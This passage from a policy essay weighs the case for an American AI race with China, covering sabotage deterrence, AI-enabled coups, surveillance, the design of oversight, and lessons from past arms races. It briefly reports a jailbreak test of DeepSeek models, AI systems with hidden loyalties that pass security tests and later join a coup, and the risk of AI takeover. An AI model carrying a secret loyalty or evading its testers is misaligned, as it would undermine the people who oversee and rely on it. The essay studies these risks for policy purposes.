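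Another reason Anthropic considers American leadership safer is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good evidence that American models are better protected against misuse, but much weaker evidence that American companies could control a superintelligence, which would require methods no country yet has.

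### How racing could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing but argue that they count against it. The first is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

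The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret or if China expected to win. But a well-informed China would understand the stakes, and a project of that size could hardly stay secret. If China expected to win, it would have to be so close behind that the United States might lose. Katzke and Futerman see a similar problem with control, because an AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Even if the project avoided both dangers, it would give the people in charge extraordinary power at home.

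This argument works best against people who expect a decisive advantage. It does little to weaken Prasad and Welch's case for keeping an economic lead. The premise about well-informed governments is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless activity. But they believe either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Governments also cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

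Instead of racing, Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, enforced by inspections. They think inspectors could recognize a superintelligence project because it would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. This description fits a secret government programme better than the present industry, where companies develop their most powerful models to sell to ordinary customers. If superintelligence grew out of commercial models, inspectors would find it harder to recognize, and both governments would have more to lose by accepting limits.

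The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving alignment would remove only some of the danger. AI that did what its owners wanted could still help them commit atrocities, and competition might push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. They use these arguments to change the payoffs in the game from the previous section. If both sides race, each now gets 1 instead of 2, because the risks are greater. A side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because dominance is doubtful. If neither races, each gets 5 instead of 3, because cooperation would reduce the risks further.

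The new payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which holding back is the better choice only if the rival also holds back. Against a rival that races, holding back still brings 0 and racing brings 1. The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that American conduct affects China's, and only evidence about Chinese behaviour can test that claim.

Abiri also cites more immediate dangers to challenge the assumption of a net security gain. He argues that without rules, companies have too little reason to label fake images and videos or to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The best reply is that American rules do not bind developers abroad. If a Chinese company published a model that helped people make pathogens, the United States would face the threat regardless of its own laws, and might need better AI to defend itself.

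Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, illustrates the value of developing a capability first. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and developers of the web browser Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American systems. But the benefit also depended on caution, because an immediate public release would have given attackers the same tool. The example is therefore a much stronger argument for staying ahead than for dropping safeguards to do so.

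### Weighing a rival's victory against catastrophe

Two people could agree on all the facts above and still disagree about racing. Suppose racing would lower the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 5 points. Leaving other effects aside, racing is worthwhile only if Chinese domination would be at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. In general, the threshold is the added chance of catastrophe divided by the reduction in the chance of domination. Evidence can help estimate both changes in probability, but how bad each outcome would be is largely a value judgement.

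Someone who thinks an AI-backed dictatorship could last forever may consider it nearly as bad as extinction, while someone who thinks people could eventually recover from domination may consider extinction worse because it is final. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

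The probabilities are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But power-seeking AI might not cause a catastrophe, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the danger would come from racing. Racing might even make Chinese domination more likely. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but if the United States provoked it into trying, China might succeed.

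### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a third position, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each power threatens to disable any rival project that aims at superintelligence, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Neither side builds superintelligence, because each expects the other to wreck the attempt. MAIM requires less trust than a treaty, since each government relies on its own ability to do damage.

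The main objection to this form of deterrence is that it could come to depend on missiles. A wealthy, state-backed project might use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software until hackers and spies could no longer do it serious harm. Its rival would then have to choose between letting the project continue and bombing a nuclear-armed country. The rival might also attack the wrong data centre because it suspected a hidden project there. Deterrence could fail even earlier if one government did not realize that the other considered superintelligence worth fighting over.

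Supporters can answer that racing also carries a risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which risk is greater. They expect deterrence to work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. Even a temporary delay could leave time for safety research and negotiation, though repeated threats might destroy the goodwill that negotiators need. Security experts can test how well a data centre would withstand a cyberattack, but neither government can find out in advance whether the other would order an air strike.

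## Whether one's own government can be trusted with a lead

If the United States gains a large lead in AI, its government will hold much of the resulting power. People who want that lead usually point out that elections, courts and a free press restrain American leaders more than Chinese ones. But these restraints work only while enough people can refuse to carry out unlawful orders, and AI could take over much of the work those people do. Someone can therefore think the American government is far better than the Chinese one today and still doubt that it would stay better after gaining such a lead.

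### How AI could weaken checks on power

Dean Ball, who helped write *America's AI Action Plan* and now works at OpenAI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers need soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes, and any of these groups can stop cooperating. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cites the East German border guards who refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a ruler would have much less need to bargain with the public. Ball warns that people could lose their influence in this way while elections carried on as usual.

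*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy:

1. A president or commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person alone, so nobody is left to refuse.
2. The head of an AI project builds a secret loyalty into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the armed forces have deployed them.
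3. A few people in a company or government have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They use it to gather power until they can take over.

Competition with China could make all of these easier. A government in a hurry might put AI into its armed forces before testing it properly. It would also want to keep its best models secret, which would limit access to a few people.

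Mass surveillance needs much less advanced AI. American agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies, and most people were protected because nobody had time to read it. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says that profiling millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical but is now trivial. Patel estimates what it would cost to watch the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumes that a model reads one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. The cost would be about $315 a year per camera, or $31.5 billion in total. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the total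 to about $300 million within two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, much of which belongs to shops and householders, but a government could follow its critics without watching every camera.

Propaganda is a more speculative danger, because it depends on how far AI can change people's minds and not only on how much data computers can process. Amodei worries about AI agents that get to know people over years and use that knowledge to shape their opinions. Combined with surveillance, such agents could help a government find opponents and win them over or isolate them before they organize.

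Better alignment would not remove these dangers. Patel observes that success at making AI follow instructions would produce an army of perfectly obedient AI workers. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate rests partly on gut feeling, so the ranking of routes to that outcome is more informative than the number. The two likeliest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Staying ahead of China would help to prevent the autocratic takeover but would do nothing to stop an elected leader from seizing power with a company's help.

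### Arming democracies within limits

Amodei tries to guard against both dangers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranks the actors he most fears would use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries other than China with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. He wants to deny China chips and to supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies. He would let them use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

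Under this rule, Amodei would forbid governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI military strategists, which democracies may need to defend themselves. With these, he mainly fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and concedes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He would support new civil-liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

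Critics doubt the rule from opposite sides. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude runs in classified networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. It concluded that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home even if nobody crossed his red lines. In Hoffman's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* (2026), David Ulevitch, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, sides with the government and rejects the idea that technology companies should keep control of an off switch. Even Patel, who praises Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits, thinks it reasonable for armed forces to avoid equipment that a supplier could disable.

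A company's refusal also protects the public only temporarily. Patel expects freely available models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, and an agency could then run one of those instead. Amodei's limits would then have to be law to bind the government whichever model it used.

### Repression at home and danger abroad

Amodei ranks China first because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He also writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. One objection is that how a state treats its own citizens does not show whether it will attack anyone else, since democracies have started wars and some dictatorships have left their neighbours alone. Americans worried about their own safety should therefore ask whether China is aggressive. If Washington treats every autocracy as an enemy, it may also create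 the hostility it fears.

One reply is that intentions matter less when one country becomes overwhelmingly strong. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. A government with such an advantage might later decide to use it, and in an autocracy few people could stop the government. This is a good reason to worry about a large Chinese lead, but people in other countries could worry about a large American lead for much the same reason, especially if AI had weakened the checks on an American president.

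Another reply is that repression matters even if it stays within one country. A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would be a disaster for more than a billion people in China, and Amodei notes that China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. But an American lead of a few months would do little for Chinese citizens, because their government can watch them with models well behind the frontier. This reply is therefore a better argument for restricting China's access to chips, or for Amodei's proposed international taboo on AI-powered repression, than for building American AI faster.

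The objection works against anyone who infers a foreign threat from China's form of government alone, but it does not show that China is harmless. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, which is evidence of a foreign threat regardless of how China is governed.

### Four conclusions from distrust

People who distrust their government with AI disagree about what follows, and some hold more than one of the views below.

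Some want to keep AI in private hands and move fast. David Sacks, who advised the Trump White House on AI, argued that competition between several companies spreads power and helps America win (Fortune, 2025). He wanted to avoid an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction ruled everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that trading liberty for safety has always been a loss in the long run, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The article notes that OpenAI keeps its own models closed.

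This view assumes that no company will get far ahead of the others. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) writes that the leading American developers are within a few months of each other, but warns that the leader could gain unprecedented power if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The forecaster nonplus puts the chance of a takeover by company leaders alone at only about 8%, mainly because their government could see them becoming too powerful and stop them. So even someone who prefers private control needs a government strong enough to act against a company.

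Others conclude that everyone should slow down because no institution is ready for this much power. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, calls for slowing down now in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He wants time to prepare security, governance and risk management. His main fear is AI itself taking over, which he thinks would be about as likely as not if people built it as fast and as easily as they could. But a slowdown would also postpone the day when governments can replace human soldiers and officials with AI, giving legislators time to decide who should control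 it.

A third group would build legal checks before handing over the power. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against using their models for coups, audit the models for secret loyalties and share the most capable models with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that nobody can subvert all of the systems at once.

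Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), makes more detailed proposals:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures, and judges or a legal panel might control an off switch.
- Governments should not be allowed to use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance.
- Anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

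Most of these rules limit what officials do with AI and would not delay model training. People who want to stay ahead of China could therefore accept them without giving up any of the lead. Passing them in time is harder. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and a president who benefits from weak rules has little reason to hurry it. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back people seeking power. A written ban on domestic drone forces would protect citizens only if someone outside the chain of command could enforce it.

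The fourth conclusion is that no single country should be in control. Amodei told the American broadcaster CBS in September 2026 that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He suggested that democratically elected governments share control in some form, which he said would take years to arrange. His proposed coalition would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and require every member to reject AI-powered repression. China's government could see this as an alliance for dominating China. Katzke and Futerman would instead include China in a shared system of control, which lowers that risk but makes it much harder to agree on a common rule against repression. Either way, voters in any one country would have little say over an international body powerful enough to stop a national AI project.

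### Giving an overseer enough power, but not too much

All four conclusions require someone who can see what AI companies are doing and stop them if necessary. A government with that authority could threaten to block a model unless its developer helped with surveillance or made the model more flattering to the president. Patel thinks the vocabulary of AI risk would make this easy. Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticized the administration's tariffs, or treat a refusal to assist with mass surveillance as a threat to national security. He sees no way to design a general AI regulator that would not tempt a power-hungry leader. He would instead ban specific destructive uses of AI and limit what the government may do with it.

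But having no AI regulator doesn't protect a country's companies from its government. In its 2026 conflicts with Anthropic, Washington relied on export and procurement laws written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such improvised control "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than control through statutes. In *Locked Down* (2026), Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever anyone prefers, and says they could make that control permanent by using the best AI to watch everyone else's chips and models. If he is right, refusing to write a law leaves the president with more discretion.

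The "morally binding" pledge that company executives signed at the White House in September 2026 shows that self-regulation has its own weakness. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, explains that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, regards Trump's executive branch as corrupt but still rejects self-regulation. In *Slippery slop* (2026), she proposes that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs use existing law against AI companies while Congress writes rules for mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her position shows that a person can distrust the president and still trust judges or state officials, so the power to oversee AI could be divided among people who don't all answer to the White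 House.

Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Patel's worry applies most to loss of control, because officials could describe a model that refused an illegal order as out of control. A law could reduce this risk by naming the tests a model must pass and stating that refusing to break the law never counts as failing.

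Independent evaluators make it harder for officials to invent a danger and for companies to hide one. They may also make it easier for rivals to show restraint, since Fudenberg and Koh found that companies could gain by letting outsiders see their progress. Ball told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs. He preferred private verification bodies that the government licenses and audits.

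Such bodies also need protection from the companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let developers pay their own evaluators, and that the company promised to rewrite parts of it after criticism. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A public body could remove much of that incentive by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and supervise organizations that verify AI risks. These states may provide early evidence on how well such auditing works.

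Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that this authority works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They want Congress to create a new expert agency for technology. Such an agency would give the evaluators' findings legal force, though a president might still try to fill it with loyalists.

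Courts could check such an agency, but they are slow, and a dangerous model may spread around the world within hours of its release. Congress could let the agency stop a release at once and have the order lapse after a few weeks unless a judge confirmed it. This would give the public some protection from reckless companies and companies some protection from vindictive officials. Leicht would also divide power between civilian and intelligence agencies and between the president and Congress. An agency that wants to use a model for spying should not be the only one inspecting it, because it would have a reason to keep quiet about what the model can do.

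Secrecy could defeat all of these arrangements. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The court's approval offered little protection because nobody outside could challenge the government's reading of the law. Evaluators who examine commercial models would also miss what an agency did with a modified copy on a classified network. Checking that would require inspectors with security clearances who reported to Congress as well as to the president. It would also require rules for publishing the government's legal interpretations even when its operations stayed secret.

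## Evidence from past arms races

Governments have often asked citizens to accept claims about a rival without seeing the evidence. Historians can now check some of those claims against the rival's own records. Past arms races also offer evidence on whether a rival keeps going regardless of what the other side does, how long a lead lasts and whether rivals can hold each other to limits. Writers tend to pick cases in which someone made a spectacular mistake, so these examples don't show how often fears about a rival are wrong.

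### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939, eight months after two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt approved a programme to build one in October 1941. At its peak the Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of American GDP. Many of its scientists, especially refugees from Europe, joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

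Germany never made a comparable effort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) reports that German physicists and the armaments chief, Albert Speer, concluded in June 1942 that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and labour were also short. The Allies learned this much later through Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the invading troops into Europe. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had determined that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

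The project carried on regardless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the project had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, Leo Szilard, who had worked with Einstein on the 1939 letter, and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. By then officials wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and they no longer saw the defeat of Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, as a reason to stop.

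According to the Bulletin, the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that they brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that Stalin's death in 1953 might have made international control easier if the bomb had come later. That is speculation, but there is good evidence that American speed helped the Soviet Union, the next rival. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Some Americans who had overestimated Germany's progress had expected the Soviet bomb to take a decade.

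For those four years the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but did not come to dominate the world. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, stresses the self-restraint of Truman's government. The country also had few bombs at first. Even a dramatic lead therefore need not become a decisive strategic advantage, though a government determined to exploit a larger lead might still succeed.

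### The missile gap

The next false alarm was about bombers. American officers counted 28 long-range Soviet bombers at a Moscow air show in 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. By 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviets would have 500 within four or five years. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then noticed from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force believed.

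Before the two sides had settled this dispute, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. According to a chapter by Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, analysts then replaced the forecast of 500 bombers with one of 500 missiles. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union could have that many between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

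By February 1960, forecasters expected a slower Soviet build-up. The table compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts later established, as given by Bird and Bird.

| Date | Actual number | Forecast by the intelligence community | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

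The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States itself had about 40 ICBMs that year.

Analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none of where the missiles were. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so finding no launch sites proved little. Yet one CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of such an effort. Most analysts also assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy America's bombers in a surprise attack, and a large missile force fitted that assumption. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, and their estimates were more accurate.

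Satellites largely settled the question. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all the spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union combined. In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still estimated about 50, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later recalled this estimate as exactly four, a figure that is correct for mid-1961 but comes from later analysis.

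Soviet leaders had chosen to stay behind for a while. Their first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 they decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid this weakness by boasting in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs gave him access to what American intelligence believed. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali says Soviet records show that leaders worried about collapsing balconies on apartment blocks and feared an American attack.

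The premise that the rival was going as fast as it could was therefore wrong. It is harder to say whether American speed then made the Soviet Union hurry. Soviet launchers rose from 4 to 91 in the two years after mid-1961, while the American force was also growing. This fits the security dilemma, but Soviet engineers had begun work on the better missile before the United States deployed any ICBMs, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

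### What citizens could know

President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. He could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the spy flights, which he kept secret even from Congress. Senators mostly heard the Air Force's figures and did not know that the Army and Navy expected only about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who pressed the issue, got information from a man who worked for the Atlas missile's manufacturer. RAND's analysts also relied on Air Force estimates.

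Each service's forecast supported its case for funding. The Air Force, which would receive most of the new missiles, forecast the largest threat, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the smallest. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but other officials dismissed their figures, partly because their interest in a low estimate was so obvious.

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 officials had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that Republicans accused Kennedy of a "grand deception". Kennedy later joked on a secretly recorded tape that he had helped to spread the myth.

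Deception was partly responsible for the missile gap scare, but the uncertainty was also real. The CIA's internal review, *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), contains a February 1961 briefing note in which the head of the estimating board admitted that nobody knew how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof came only from a satellite mission late that year. In the review, the CIA maintains that its estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. The agency had an interest in that conclusion, though it also admitted that it had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force.

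A voter in 1960 could not check whether the missile gap was real. Trusting Eisenhower would have led to the right answer, and anyone who suspected him of hiding a danger would have believed in a gap that did not exist. But officials who trusted the secret estimate of December 1957 were badly wrong. So general trust or distrust of the government is a poor guide to whether a claim based on secret evidence is true. It helps more to know who would gain if people believed the claim, and whether agencies with different interests agree. Americans would face the same difficulty if officials announced, on secret evidence, that China was about to build superintelligence.

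### Cheating on a ban

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States had stopped. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but according to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union built its programme at least partly because its leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too.

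The convention did not provide for routine inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

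This is the strongest of these cases for people who doubt that a pause would be mutual. It also shows that Western intelligence missed a real threat, after years of overestimating missile numbers. But there is little reason to think that continuing the American programme would have stopped the Soviet one, since Soviet leaders already believed they were in a race. The United States could also stop without losing its ability to deter an attack, because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up a lead in AI might have nothing comparable to rely on.

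### Limits that each side could check

Limits on nuclear weapons worked better, largely because each side could see whether the other was keeping to them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of ICBM launchers, at 1,054 and about 1,600 respectively, and limited their missile defences. They used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. After American satellites spotted a large radar station in Siberia in 1983, Washington accused Moscow of breaking the treaty on missile defences. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the station.

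Inspectors later supplemented satellite monitoring. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 shorter-range missiles, and each inspected the other's work. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

These agreements had gaps and eventually ended. The 1972 freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their warhead totals grew. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, for decades two governments that deeply distrusted each other kept to most of the limits they could check.

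Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss such limits until it had caught up. He still thinks China has reason to negotiate over AI now, because it is behind and so vulnerable to an American cyberattack. But the Soviet precedent suggests that a country that is behind may refuse limits that would keep it there. An American offer would probably have to include something that made it safer for China to stay behind, such as limits on how the United States used its lead.

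### How AI differs from bombs and missiles

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, likens the present to the years of America's atomic monopoly, though he calls the comparison with nuclear weapons "admittedly imperfect". He fears Beijing might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before the United States can exploit its advantage. He wants the United States and China to stop the spread of models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb.

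Governments ran the bomb and missile programmes, however, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. An agreement would therefore have to bind companies that are also racing each other, and it would affect products that millions of people use. Nuclear technology, by contrast, went into weapons first, and governments could limit warheads without taking anything away from consumers. Ferguson notes that the first power station came six years after the first bomb, and that the world now has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors.

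Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical of the comparison with the nuclear arms race. They do not yet see the same secrecy and control of technology in AI, and they think losing control of AI is a danger that earlier races did not pose. That danger makes a mistaken race over AI more dangerous than one over missiles. Belief in a missile gap left the United States with more missiles than it needed, but people still controlled them.

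In 1958 no American had seen a Soviet missile up close, but anyone can now test a Chinese AI model once its developer has released it. Estimates of China's position therefore need not depend on secret sources alone. A government or company can still hide its best model, or pretend to have a better one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could easily fake progress in AI and draw others into chasing abilities that may be impossible to achieve. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had much the same effect until satellites showed they were false.

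Satellites would be less help with AI than they were with missiles. They can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computers or to records of their use, and a developer might still make a software breakthrough that ran on hardware the inspectors had already approved. Checking an AI agreement would be easier in some ways than finding a hidden germ laboratory, but much harder than counting missile launchers.

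## How US officials and companies have used competition with China

People who warn Washington about Chinese AI often also ask for something, such as money, relief from rules, or limits on what others may sell. Much of what they have written and said is public, so anyone can compare their requests with their claims about China.

Such claims multiplied after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI news site Transformer's history of the lobbying, recounts that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a "sales pitch". At a Senate hearing in 2018, after a scandal over users' data, Mark Zuckerberg,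 the head of Facebook (now Meta), warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

### Public money and chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made an early official version of the argument in its March 2021 *Final Report*, which offers "a strategy for winning the AI era". Congress had ordered the study, and Eric Schmidt led the 15 commissioners, who included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to VentureBeat, they presented China as the first threat to America's technological dominance since the Second World War and called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment". They also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

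Several commissioners worked for companies that could expect some of this money. But the commission held about 15 hours of its meetings in public and released more than 2,500 pages of records. It also said the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology, a view Klein quotes in the South China Morning Post.

In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further on trade. As Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition*, new rules banned sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the machines for making them. The rules also restricted Americans from helping Chinese chip developers and covered foreign products made with American technology. The Commerce Department justified the rules by saying that China used advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier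 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US export controls on chips partly to a fear that China would reach AGI first. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. In this case, competition with China led to more regulation of business, and American chip companies lost sales in a very large market as a result.

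### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

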